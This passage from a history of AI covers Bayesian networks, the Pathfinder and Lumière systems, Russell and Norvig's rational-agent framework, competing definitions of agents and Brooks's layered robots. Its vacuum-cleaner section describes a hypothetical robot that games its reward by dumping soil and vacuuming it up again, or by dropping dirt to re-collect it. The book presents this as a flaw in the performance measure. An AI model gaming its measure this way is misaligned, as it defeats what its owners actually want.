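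A variable with many parents still needs a large table. One remedy is a standard pattern called noisy-OR, which assumes that each cause fails to produce the effect independently of the others. Suppose a cold fails to cause a fever 60% of the time, and flu fails to cause one 20% of the time. If someone has both, and no other cause of fever, the probability that they have no fever is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. With 10 possible causes, the designer supplies 10 numbers instead of 1,024.

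### How a program calculates the answer

A program can answer any question by adding up joint probabilities, but a large network has too many of them. Pearl published a faster method in 1982 for networks shaped like trees, and a year later he and Jin Kim extended it to any network in which at most one path connects any two variables. For each link, the program calculates a "message", a short list of numbers that summarises all the evidence on one side of the link.

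The alarm calculation above works this way. John's call sends the alarm variable the message (0.90, 0.05), meaning the call has probability 0.90 if the alarm is ringing and 0.05 if it isn't. Mary's call sends (0.70, 0.01). The program multiplies the two messages to get (0.63, 0.0005), combines the result with the alarm's own table and the probability of an earthquake, and passes two numbers to the burglary variable. There it multiplies them by the starting probabilities and rescales. In a tree, sending messages in both directions along every link updates every variable, so the work grows in proportion to the total size of the tables.

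Simple message passing fails when there are two paths between the same variables. In an earthquake, for example, John and Mary might hear the alarm but not call, because they assume the earthquake set it off. To represent this, the designer adds arrows from Earthquake to both calls. John's call now affects the probability of an earthquake both directly and through the alarm. Simple message passing would treat these as separate pieces of evidence, much as MYCIN double-counted a copied laboratory result.

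The statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a solution in 1988, now known as the junction-tree method. It groups variables into clusters so that the clusters form a tree:

1. Link any two parents that share a child, and ignore the direction of the arrows.
2. Add links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
3. Make a cluster of each largest group of variables that are all linked to one another.
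4. Join the clusters into a tree, so that any variable in two clusters is also in every cluster between them.

In the extended alarm network, the clusters are {Burglary, Earthquake, Alarm}, {Earthquake, Alarm, John calls} and {Earthquake, Alarm, Mary calls}. The program then passes messages between clusters to compute exact answers. However, each cluster needs a table with an entry for every combination of its members' values. Three yes-or-no variables have only eight combinations, but a densely connected network can produce a cluster of 30 variables, which again requires a table with about a billion entries.

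In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a method that is always fast. So rearranging the calculation is unlikely to make it fast for every network. Cooper's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each statement in the puzzle becomes a fair coin toss, each condition becomes a variable that depends on a few of the tosses, and a final variable is true only if every condition holds. The final variable has a probability above zero of being true exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that was fast for all networks would also solve all such puzzles quickly. Programs that used probability still faced the problem of computing time that had troubled the logical programs of the 1960s.

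Researchers therefore turned to approximations. The simplest is to simulate many days from the tables and count the outcomes. This is wasteful when the evidence is rare, since both neighbours call on only about two days in a thousand and the program discards the rest. A better method, likelihood weighting, fixes the calls as having happened and weights each simulated day by how probable they were on that day. Another method, Gibbs sampling, starts from a complete guess and repeatedly redraws one variable at a time, given the values of nearby variables in the graph. Some researchers also ran Pearl's message passing on networks with loops, where it isn't guaranteed to be right, and found that it often came close. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximation with a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard, so none of these methods is reliable for every network. Many real networks,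 however, are sparse enough for exact methods.

### Pathfinder

One of the most thorough tests of Bayesian networks was in medicine. Pathfinder, a project that Stanford University and the University of Southern California began in 1983, helped pathologists identify diseases from lymph node samples. This is difficult work, and in one study of malignant lymphoma, specialists had to change general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases in up to 65% of cases.

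Heckerman and colleagues call Pathfinder a normative expert system, one that follows probability and decision theory instead of imitating an expert's reasoning steps. They argued that imitation also copies an expert's mistakes, such as forgetting how rare a disease is. They came to this view gradually. Their first version used logical rules, and its irrelevant questions frustrated its expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani. They considered fuzzy logic but found specialists disagreed about what words like "rare" meant. One specialist called a type of cell "rare" if a given area contained one to five, and another allowed up to ten. They solved this by asking the specialists to agree on definitions.

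The next version used a simple form of Shafer's belief functions, and Nathwani was satisfied with it. Then the programmers switched to Bayes' rule without telling him. Heckerman recalls in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988) that Nathwani ran several cases and exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

Heckerman then compared three methods formally, giving each the same probabilities from Nathwani:

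- "Simple Bayes" applies Bayes' rule and assumes that all observations are conditionally independent once the disease is known.
- The odds-likelihood method, a close relative of certainty factors, also assumes independence when the disease is absent.
- "Naive Dempster–Shafer" is the group's own version of belief functions.

The program covered 51 diseases. Heckerman drew 26 cases at random, each with a different diagnosis, and a trainee pathologist entered what she saw through the microscope.

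*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) tested whether a Bayesian network made the program's diagnoses more accurate. By then Pathfinder covered more than 60 diseases and over 100 features visible under a microscope. Pathfinder 1 used simple Bayes, while Pathfinder 2 used a network that represented connections between features. For example, in some diseases, abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) make it much more likely that the channels between them have been damaged. The test used 53 cases, and a pathologist who did not specialise in lymph nodes entered the features.

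Both studies used two measures. The first was Nathwani's rating, from 0 to 10, of each program's list of probabilities, which he gave without knowing which program had produced it. The second was the harm, or loss, from wrong diagnoses. Nathwani looked at the same features and wrote down his own probabilities, which served as the standard. To judge how bad each possible mistake would be, he imagined that he was the patient and stated what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to be healthy again. The loss is the difference in expected utility between the best diagnosis under his probabilities and the program's diagnosis, measured in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death.

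| Study and method | Mean rating (0–10) | Mean loss (micromorts) | Diagnoses that matched the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, simple Bayes | 8.52 | 831 | 17 of 24 |
| 1988, odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 831 | 17 of 24 |
| 1988, naive Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 10,587 | 12 of 24 |
| 1991, simple Bayes (Pathfinder 1) | 7.99 | 340 | 47 of 53 |
| 1991, Bayesian network (Pathfinder 2) | 8.94 | 16 | 50 of 53 |

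The losses in the two studies are not comparable, because the cases and Nathwani's utilities differed.

The 1988 result contradicted researchers who thought that the choice of method hardly mattered in large systems. Using naive Dempster–Shafer instead of simple Bayes was equivalent to adding a risk of death of about one in a hundred. This is weak evidence against Shafer's approach, though. Heckerman writes that the designers of the naive version, himself included, knew little about uncertain reasoning at the time. Their version had an obvious fault: an observation that ruled out a disease did not change the program's degree of belief in it. The study also dropped two of the 26 cases because Nathwani found the lists of features confusing. In those two cases, simple Bayes and odds-likelihood had both given every disease a probability of zero, so dropping the cases excluded these methods' worst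 failures from the results.

In the 1991 study, the network needed 74,854 probabilities. Nathwani supplied 13,736 of them and the software computed the rest. He had supplied 16,620 for Pathfinder 1, so the more realistic model required fewer judgments from him. Building it took about 40 hours longer, mostly to work out which features depended on which. The improvement was worth about $6,000 per patient at the $20 per micromort that Nathwani said he would pay to avoid small risks. At that rate, the extra work would pay for itself after three cases.

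Modelling dependence accounted for only part of the improvement. The network's rating was clearly higher in 12 cases and clearly lower in three. Modelling dependence helped in eight of the 12. In three of those eight, the pathologist had observed features that were connected. In the other five the benefit was indirect, because Nathwani gave better probabilities when he could consider one feature at a time in light of another. Some of the remaining gains came from what he had learned about the diseases since he built Pathfinder 1.

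The difference in ratings is unlikely to be due to chance (a significance level of 0.007), but the evidence for a difference in losses is weaker (0.08). Pathfinder 1's loss came entirely from six cases and Pathfinder 2's from three. A single expert supplied the knowledge, the utilities, the ratings and the standard. Koller's later lecture slides, *Application*, credit the standard to an "expert panel", which makes the result sound more independent than it was. Heckerman and Nathwani concluded that the program was at least as accurate as its expert. But a normative system was meant to correct the expert's mistakes, and their study could not show the program doing so because it counted every departure from his opinion as an error.

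The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling a version of Pathfinder called Intellipath in 1988, and by about 1992 it had some 200 users. The developers later added the Bayesian network version and planned clinical trials. Pathfinder displayed the probabilities of possible diagnoses and suggested which feature to look for next. The developers did not let it recommend a diagnosis, because the best choice could change with a patient's preferences.

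### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Several of Pathfinder's developers moved to Microsoft, where they used the same methods to help people having trouble with software. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a system that estimates what a user is trying to do and whether they would welcome help.

The project began in 1993 with an experiment in which volunteers worked on tasks in Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet program. The volunteers believed that an experimental help system was watching them, but experts in another room were watching their screens and typing the advice. The experts could often work out what someone wanted, but they were usually uncertain. Bad advice was harmful because volunteers took it seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly, and gave more of the same advice.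 With practice, the experts became more cautious and used phrases such as "if you are trying to do x, then...".

The researchers identified useful evidence from these sessions, such as searching through several menus, pausing suddenly or undoing an action. They built a Bayesian network that covered about 40 problems in Excel. A pause makes it more likely that the user wants help, but a distraction could also explain the pause. Actions counted for less as they got older, and the program kept a record of what each user knew how to do. If the user typed a question, the program combined the words with the recent actions. When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, a small window appeared, and if the user ignored it, it showed an apology and disappeared. The user could raise or lower the threshold with a slider in the window.

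In January 1997 Microsoft released the Office Assistant, an animated character whose default form, a paperclip, became known as Clippy. It covered thousands of possible goals in each program, but it left out much of the prototype:

| | Lumière prototype | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User's skill | Kept a lasting profile | Ignored it |
| Recent actions | Combined patterns over time | Considered a few of the latest actions |
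| Typed questions | Combined them with actions | Analysed the words alone |
| Offering help unasked | Used the probability that help was wanted | Did not use Bayesian inference |

The Assistant did interrupt people, but Horvitz, in *Lumiere Project*, attributes this to a fairly simple set of rules that the Office team added to bring the character forward with tips. The researchers had worried that this would distract users. Salon reported in 1997 that Horvitz was already playing down the Assistant's intelligence. Many users disliked it. According to Encyc's *Office Assistant*, Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP and removed it in Office 2007.

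So it would be unfair to blame Clippy's interruptions on Bayesian inference. It is harder to say whether people would have welcomed the full prototype more, because Horvitz and colleagues give no figures for how often it guessed correctly, and even the human experts in their experiment distracted people with wrong guesses.

### Learning and causes

Pathfinder and Lumière both depended on probabilities from experts. During the 1990s researchers increasingly estimated these probabilities from data. If the alarm has rung 200 times and John called 180 of those times, the estimate for his table is 0.90. With less data, a program can treat the expert's opinion as a number of earlier observations and add the real ones. In 1992 Gregory Cooper and Edward Herskovits published a method for learning the arrows as well. It scores a graph by how probable the graph makes the data, and adds parents to each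 variable one at a time as long as the score improves. It searches this way because even ten variables allow too many graphs to check them all.

Data of this kind cannot always show which way an arrow should point. Records of burglaries and alarms fit a network with an arrow from Alarm to Burglary just as well as one with the arrow reversed. The direction makes no difference for predicting one from the other, but it matters a great deal for working out what will happen if someone changes something. Pearl studied this problem in his later work, which he collected in *Causality* (2000).

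Pearl distinguished seeing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. If the owner hears the alarm ring, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1% to about 37%. If she sets the alarm off herself with the test button, the probability should stay at 0.1%. To represent pressing the button, Pearl fixes Alarm as true and deletes the arrows that point to it, since burglaries and earthquakes no longer decide whether it rings. The arrows that leave Alarm remain, so John still calls with probability 0.90. If the network instead had an arrow from Alarm to Burglary, the same procedure would wrongly predict that pressing the button makes a burglary more likely.

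## What is a rational agent, and how did it become the textbook view of AI?

A program can use a Bayesian network to calculate how likely things are, but the network doesn't determine what the program should do. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published a textbook that focused on choosing actions. They described AI as the design of agents and judged every program, whether it played chess or drove a taxi, by whether it acted rationally.

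### The definition

*Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the book's first edition (Russell and Norvig, 1995), defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and a program may have only keystrokes as input and characters as output. A percept is what the sensors deliver at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything they have delivered so far.

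To judge an agent, we need a performance measure, which is an outside standard of success. Russell and Norvig rejected asking the agent how well it had done, because some agents couldn't answer and others would deceive themselves, like people who fail to get something and then say they never wanted it. The period we measure also matters, because scoring a cleaning robot on its first hour favours one that starts fast and then stops.

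An ideal rational agent takes the action with the highest expected score, given its percept sequence and its built-in knowledge:

best action = the *a* that maximizes E(score | percepts so far, built-in knowledge, *a*)

Here E is the expected score, so the calculation is the same as for expected utility. The difference is that the score comes from the observer's standard and need not appear in the agent's program.

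### Rationality without omniscience

Rationality depends on expected results, so a rational agent can still fail. Russell and Norvig imagine someone who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées and, with no traffic nearby, starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and flattens him. Crossing was still rational, because it nearly always works and he could not have foreseen the door. Someone with a radar for falling doors would have been more successful, but no more rational. If we required agents to do whatever turns out best, nobody could build one without a way to see the future.

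But an agent can be irrational for failing to gather information. A person who crosses a busy road without looking has no percept of the approaching truck, but a rational agent would have looked first. Suppose a taxi program must choose between a motorway that takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 minutes on the tenth, and back roads that always take 30. The motorway averages 24 minutes, so choosing it is rational, even on the day of the traffic jam. If the program can check a reliable traffic report, which takes one minute, it can avoid the jams by using the back roads on those days. Its average then falls to 1 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 22 minutes, so checking the report is rational if the measure is speed.

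### The vacuum cleaner that brings in dirt

Russell and Norvig explain performance measures mainly through the example of a robot that vacuums a floor. We might score it by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote they warn that "you often get what you ask for". A clever agent could bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score.

Suppose a room gathers 20 grams of dust a day. A robot that removes all of it scores 20, while one that first tips 500 grams of soil onto the carpet and then removes everything scores 520, though the floor ends the day no cleaner. If both actions are available, the definition makes the second robot the rational one. The fault is in the measure. Russell and Norvig wanted to score the cleanliness of the floor, but they pointed out that this is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

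A programming exercise at the end of the same chapter also rewards the agent for collecting dirt. The simulated cleaner gets 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up, loses one point for each action, and loses 1,000 if it is away from its starting square when it turns itself off. This scoring works because the cleaner can only move forward, turn left or right, vacuum and turn off. If it could also drop a piece of dirt back on the floor, it could earn 98 points each time it dropped a piece and vacuumed it up again. So a measure that works for one agent can fail for another with more options. Russell later made this problem part of his criticism of his own framework.

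### From a table to a program

If an agent's behaviour depends only on its percept sequence, we can describe it completely with a table that lists an action for every possible sequence, but the table can be too large to build. Russell and Norvig calculate that a table for chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, a number with 155 digits. A cleaning robot on a floor of four squares can receive eight different percepts at each step and may need nine steps to finish, so its table would have 8 + 8² + … + 8⁹ = 153,391,688 entries. If we drop two sensors that it doesn't need on such a small floor, 1,022 entries are enough.

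Russell and Norvig objected that nobody could fill in the table, that it would be useless if the environment changed unexpectedly, and that an agent would take far too long to learn so many entries. They didn't think calling the table unintelligent was enough, since it would behave exactly as its designer wanted.

A short program can often produce the same behaviour. A calculator's square-root function doesn't store a list of roots. It starts with a guess *z* for the root of *x* and repeatedly replaces it with:

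z − (z² − x) / (2z)

A short program can approximate the square root of 2 by improving a first guess of 1 to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Russell and Norvig hoped to find similarly short programs for much more general tasks.

All their agent programs share a skeleton, which runs once for each new percept:

1. Update the memory with the percept.
2. Choose the best action, given the memory.
3. Record the action in the memory and carry it out.

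The program receives only one percept at a time, so it has to store anything it will need later. The skeleton also leaves out the performance measure. A program can perform well without representing that measure, as the square-root program does.

### Four designs

Russell and Norvig describe four ways to fill in this skeleton, using an automated taxi as their example.

A simple reflex agent responds to the current percept with rules such as "if the car in front is braking, brake". It is fast, but it can't tell apart two situations that look the same. The simulated cleaner, for example, starts at home and should turn itself off when it returns. A clean home square produces the same percept both times, so a rule that turns the cleaner off at the end would also turn it off at the beginning.

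An agent with internal state keeps track of things it can't currently see. When the taxi's camera faces forward, the program still needs to estimate where the cars in the next lane are. It updates this estimate using knowledge of how the world changes independently of the agent, such as an overtaking car getting closer, and of how the agent's actions affect the world.

A goal-based agent also considers the future. At a junction, the correct turn depends on where the passenger is going, so the program works out where each turn leads and picks one that reaches the destination. This makes the program easier to change. If it starts to rain, we can update its estimate of how well the brakes work, and every decision that depends on braking will change too. For a reflex agent, we would have to rewrite many separate rules.

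A utility-based agent can also compare different ways of reaching the goal. Many routes get the passenger to the airport, but some are faster and others safer. A goal only separates success from failure, so the agent uses a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, to trade speed against safety. It can weigh an important goal it will probably miss against a minor one it will probably achieve. Russell and Norvig claim that any rational agent can be described as having a utility function, but only this design needs to store one.

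Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM calls the four designs a hierarchy of intelligence. They become more flexible, but the most flexible design isn't always the best. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Russell and Norvig's third edition (2010), gives the example of touching a hot stove, where a reflex usually works better than deliberation.

### Environments

Which design works depends on the environment. Russell and Norvig classify environments by five properties:

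| Property | Meaning | Chess without a clock | Backgammon | Poker | Part-picking robot | Taxi driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible | The sensors show everything relevant to the choice. | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deterministic | The current state and the agents' actions fix the next state. | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Episodic | Each decision stands alone, so there is no need to plan ahead. | No | No | No | Yes | No |
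| Static | Nothing changes while the agent is deciding. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discrete | There is a limited number of distinct percepts and actions. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Some of these answers depend on the agent. For example, poker would be deterministic for a player who could track the order of the cards in the deck. A simulated environment can also be harder than a physical one. A program flying a detailed simulation of a Boeing 747 has a harder task than a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt under constant lighting and can only accept or reject them.

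The classification helps explain why logical rules suited SHRDLU's simulated blocks much better than medical diagnosis. The simulation had four of the five convenient properties, and lacked the fifth only because SHRDLU's actions affected later ones. Russell and Norvig say that medical diagnosis, like taxi driving, has none of the five. A doctor can't see the disease directly, treatments have uncertain effects, and the patient may get worse while the doctor thinks.

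A fair test also needs more than one environment, because a chess program that exploits one opponent's weaknesses may play badly against everyone else. Russell and Norvig therefore recommend averaging an agent's score over a class of environments, weighted by how likely each one is.

### Clocks, thermostats and light switches

The definition of an agent is so broad that Russell and Norvig apply it to a clock, which has no percepts and almost always does the right thing by moving its hands. If its owner flies from California to Australia, the clock will show the wrong time, but it cannot detect the journey, so by their definition it is still acting rationally.

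If the manufacturer had known about the trip and built in a mechanism to change the time on the right day, the clock would have been more successful, but Russell and Norvig would credit the designer with the intelligence. They call an agent autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. Their example of a lack of autonomy is the dung beetle, which plugs the entrance of its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball from the beetle on the way to the nest, it still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance.

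A thermostat responds to percepts by turning the heating on when the room is cold, so it fits the simple reflex design. John McCarthy went further in 1978 and argued that it can be legitimate to attribute beliefs to machines, most straightforwardly to simple ones such as thermostats. In 1990 the AI researcher Yoav Shoham tested the idea on a light switch. We could coherently describe the switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, and say that we flick it to tell it what we want. But Shoham thought this description gained us nothing, because we already understand the switch well enough to explain it more simply.

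In *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of research on agents, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of an intentional system, which is anything whose behaviour we can predict by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Since that includes a light switch, they define an agent more narrowly, as a system whose *simplest* consistent description requires beliefs and desires. A computer fits this definition more easily than a switch, because even someone with the computer's complete technical plans would struggle to use them to explain why a menu appears after a mouse click.

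This condition excludes the switch, but it also makes agency depend on the observer. Someone playing against a chess program may do best by asking what the program is trying to achieve, while a programmer fixing it may do better by reading the code.

Allen Newell had proposed something similar in 1982. At what he called the knowledge level, we describe a system only by its goals, its knowledge and its possible actions, and predict that it will choose an action it knows will lead to a goal. Like Dennett, Newell left out how the system works inside. His principle doesn't cover cases where each action has only some chance of success, and for those, Russell and Norvig used expected performance.

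Wooldridge and Jennings also found that researchers used the word "agent" in a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, an agent has four properties:

- It works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions.
- It communicates with other agents, and possibly with people.
- It responds in good time to changes in its environment.
- It takes the initiative in pursuing goals.

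"Autonomy" here means the absence of direct human control, while Russell and Norvig used the word to mean reliance on experience. In the strong sense, researchers also describe or build the agent using ideas they normally apply to people, such as knowledge, belief and obligation. The belief-desire-intention systems of the same period are examples.

Wooldridge and Jennings also describe rationality differently. In their rough definition, a rational agent acts to achieve its own goals, as far as its beliefs allow. A cleaning robot whose goal is to collect as much dirt as possible would be rational by this definition if it tipped out soil and vacuumed it up again. By Russell and Norvig's definition, it would be irrational if the performance measure were the cleanliness of the floor, which is what its owner wants. The two definitions agree only when the agent's goals match the standard by which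 we judge it.

### Is every program an agent?

By the mid-1990s the word "agent" was popular well beyond universities. Companies imagined software agents that would search computer networks for information and bargains, and the consultancy Ovum predicted that the industry would be worth $3.5 billion by 2000. Some researchers worried that the word was losing its meaning.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions of an agent and found little agreement. IBM's required an agent to act on behalf of a user or another program, while another required it to act in the physical world, which ruled out software. A list of frequently asked questions about software agents offered no authoritative definition. Franklin and Graesser objected that Russell and Norvig's definition didn't exclude any program, since input could count as perceiving and output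 as acting.

Their own definition requires an agent to be part of an environment, to sense it, and to act on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, in a way that affects what it senses later. They applied this to a payroll program that takes in hours worked and prints out payments, and concluded that it isn't an agent because its output doesn't normally affect its later input and it runs once, then waits for someone to start it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that watches the user type and corrects errors immediately might qualify. A robot whose only sensor is a camera stops being an agent in a dark room because it can no longer sense its environment.

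This definition is clearer, but the distinctions it makes are not always useful. The two spell checkers could contain the same dictionary and rules, and differ only in when they run. Only the word "normally" excludes the payroll program, since employees who receive the wrong pay may well change the records it reads next month. The thermostat counts as an agent, as does a bacterium. Franklin and Graesser accepted this and admitted that the class of agents was probably too large to be useful without further requirements.

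Russell and Norvig had less need for a sharp boundary. They wrote that the idea of an agent was a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. Calling something an agent in their sense tells us almost nothing about it, but their theory depends mostly on the idea of rationality. A designer can use that theory to compare two cleaning robots or two taxi programs without first settling whether a clock is an agent.

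### The textbooks

Russell and Norvig described an agent as a mapping from percepts to actions, and traced this idea to economics and to behaviourist psychology, which studied organisms through stimuli and responses. Jon Doyle had already proposed in 1983 that designing rational agents was the core of AI, and Eric Horvitz and colleagues had suggested in 1988 that the field should be based on maximizing expected utility. Haigh also sees the approach as a return to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control that influenced AI's founders in the 1940s and 1950s.

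*A review of Russell and Norvig's new AI text* (Subramanian, 1994) called the textbook the first attempt to present AI's technical results in terms of agents acting in real environments. Subramanian thought the chapter on agents was brilliant because it explained why researchers had built the algorithms they had. She wrote that the book presented AI as a set of related design principles "rather than a grab bag of tricks".

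Later editions sort definitions of AI into four groups, according to whether a system should think or act and whether the standard should be human behaviour or rationality, and argue for acting rationally over the other three. The third edition compares imitating people to copying birds, which engineers had to give up in favour of studying aerodynamics before they achieved flight. It also argues that acting rationally is a broader aim than reasoning correctly, because an agent must sometimes act when logic can't prove that any action is right, and that rationality has a mathematical definition, which human behaviour lacks. Russell and Norvig admit that perfect rationality takes too much computation in complicated environments, but treat it as a good starting point.

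Franklin and Graesser reported that 200 colleges and universities used the book in 1995. When the second edition came out in 2003, Russell and Norvig counted more than 600 that had adopted the first. In the new preface they called the intelligent agent their "main unifying theme" and treated vision and robotics as ways to achieve goals instead of as separate problems.

Two other textbooks took a similar approach in 1998. David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel defined their subject as the study of the design of intelligent agents. They called their book *Computational Intelligence: A Logical Approach*, so taking the agent perspective did not require giving up logic. Nils Nilsson, who had once described AI as "twelve topics in search of a subject", organised his book around increasingly capable agents. According to Kumar's *Nilsson's New Synthesis* (1998), the book begins with agents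 that simply respond to stimuli and moves on to agents that plan, reason and communicate. Nilsson introduces neural networks in the third chapter, as a way for the simplest agents to learn their responses.

Instructors who adopted Russell and Norvig's book didn't necessarily share its view of agents. Reviewers also admired the book for its broad coverage and clear algorithms, and at least one instructor who taught from it with enthusiasm spent little lecture time on the agent theme. Kumar reports an informal poll of about 80 AI instructors on what an introductory course should include. Those preparing students for jobs in industry chose topics such as search, rule-based systems and neural networks. The others chose topics such as logic, game playing and reasoning with uncertainty. Neither list included agents. This suggests that many courses continued to teach a collection of techniques,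 although the poll asked only for topics, and an instructor could use agents to connect all of them.

### How big was the change?

The third edition describes "a revolution in both the content and the methodology" of AI from 1987 onwards. Russell and Norvig say researchers began to build on existing theories instead of inventing new ones, and to support their claims with theorems or careful experiments instead of intuition and toy examples. They also stopped ignoring statistics and control theory. Their example is speech recognition, where hidden Markov models had a rigorous mathematical basis and improved steadily in blind tests. A footnote mentions that some people saw the change as a victory of the "neats", who wanted mathematical rigour, over the "scruffies", who preferred to write programs and see what worked. It adds that both approaches are important and that a new scruffy idea might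 yet disrupt the field's stability.

Haigh agrees that AI took up probability, and his column has a section called "The Probabilistic Turn". But he describes a field that was shrinking and dividing while this happened. Two general conferences dominated AI in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers were spread across about a dozen more specialised ones, on subjects such as robots, neural networks and computer vision. Several of the most successful methods also came from people who didn't regard their work as AI or who worked outside its leading departments. IBM's speech group is one example, and many neural-network researchers came from psychology, physics or electrical engineering. A textbook that collects such work under one definition can make the field look more united than it was.

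Other researchers of the period saw the field differently. In a 1996 AI textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark named three main approaches: symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life (the simulation of lifelike processes). He didn't list rational agents. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained of "a retreat into specialized subproblems" and wanted robots to interact directly with their surroundings, as insects do, instead of planning from a detailed model. By the early 2000s iRobot, which he had founded with his students, had produced millions of robotic vacuum cleaners. These robots fit Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent, but Brooks's ideas had little to do with maximizing expected utility.

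Russell and Norvig themselves report that several of the field's founders were unhappy with its direction. McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Patrick Winston and Nilsson thought researchers were putting too much effort into better applications for single tasks, such as playing chess or recognising speech, and too little into machines with general intelligence. Nilsson held this view even though he had written one of the agent textbooks.

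The evidence for a change in methods is strong, since Haigh, who is sceptical of the field's grander claims, describes much the same shift. The evidence that AI reorganised around rational agents is much weaker. Russell and Norvig gave teachers and students a common vocabulary, but most researchers continued to work on one part of an agent, such as vision, planning or learning, and presented their results at separate conferences.

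## What other kinds of agent were built in the 1990s?

Russell and Norvig judged agents by their expected performance, but few agents built in the 1990s calculated an expected utility. Some robots had no plan and no explicit goal. Other programs chose a plan and kept to it, even though recalculating might have found a better one. Software agents sorted email and searched the internet, and in 1999 NASA let one control a spacecraft.

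### Robots built in layers

Most mobile robots of the early 1980s worked in a fixed sequence. The program read the sensors, built a model of the surroundings, made a plan and sent commands to the motors. The robot couldn't run until its builders had finished every stage, and a change to one stage often forced changes to the next.

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided a robot's control system by behaviour. At level 0 the robot avoids hitting things, at level 1 it wanders, at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable, and at level 3 it builds a map and plans routes. Four higher levels covered noticing changes, reasoning about objects and making plans to alter the world. Brooks proposed to build and debug the lowest level first, then add the next on top without changing it.

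Each layer consists of small modules joined by wires that carry short messages. Each module is a finite state machine, so it is always in one of a few states and switches between them when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The modules share no memory, and no central module controls the rest. A higher layer takes control by replacing a message on its way into a lower module or blocking a lower module's output. When the higher layer stops interfering, the normal messages get through again. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture.

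One module steers the robot around obstacles. It treats every point that the sonar detects as pushing the robot away with a force that falls with the square of the distance, so an obstacle one metre away pushes four times as hard as one at two metres. The module adds these forces to a pull in the direction the robot is heading, and moves the robot if the total is large enough. If the wandering layer has supplied a random heading and the exploring layer then detects an open doorway, the exploring layer replaces that heading with the direction of the doorway. If someone steps in front of the robot, the push from the sonar still turns it aside, because the lower layers keep running. They would also keep the robot away from obstacles if the exploring layer failed.

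### Does a robot need a model of the world?

In 1986 Brooks still considered map-making "of crucial importance". Over the next few years he came to argue that detailed internal models did more harm than good. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) suggested that the design of ordinary computers had led AI researchers to a view of thought quite unlike intelligence in animals.

*Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) sets out the argument before criticising it. A robot can treat the world as its memory and look again whenever it needs information. It only needs to sense what matters for the task. In a robot that collects drinks cans, for example, the module that moves the hand could take over when the camera image stops moving and contains a streak of red. The robot doesn't have to identify the object as a can or predict what will happen when it closes its hand.

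Kirsh thought this approach could achieve a lot. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle may need little foresight, because the loose pieces and the finished part of the picture can be enough to show what goes where. But he doubted Brooks's claim that about 97% of human activity works like this. People leave themselves reminders, recall similar cases, take advice and imagine what might happen. These activities require concepts, which let people recognise a property that several things share and consider whether something else has it too. Such thinking can also be fast enough to control action. A speaker composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds.

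The simplest problem for a robot that only reacts is its lack of memory. Like any simple reflex agent, it may go down the same dead end repeatedly if two corridors look identical from a junction. Storing a single fact would prevent this. Foresight requires more than memory, because a robot deciding whether its battery will last for a trip has to estimate future conditions that it can't sense.

This is a strong objection to robots without any internal state, but the modules in Brooks's robots could store data. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history of his ideas, quotes his complaint that critics had misread him. He rejected AI's traditional ways of representing the world and explicit goals inside the machine, but he allowed "partial models of the world". Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that Brooks's robots had as much or as little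 representation as conventional ones, and that he had really rejected central control. The 1986 design supports this reading, since it included maps and plans but no module in charge.

Like decision theorists, Brooks judged a system by what it does. His levels of competence describe behaviour that an observer can check. But his robots didn't compare probabilities or utilities, because the wiring determined which behaviour the robot carried out. To make such a robot take slightly more risk in return for speed, an engineer would have to adjust its modules or connections, whereas in a utility-based agent she could change a number.

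### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents kept explicit goals and plans. The idea came from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone may want both to go to a concert and to finish some work that evening. Once she intends to go to the concert, she stops comparing the two, works out how to get there, and dismisses options that would conflict with going. Because people have limited time to think, these commitments save them effort.

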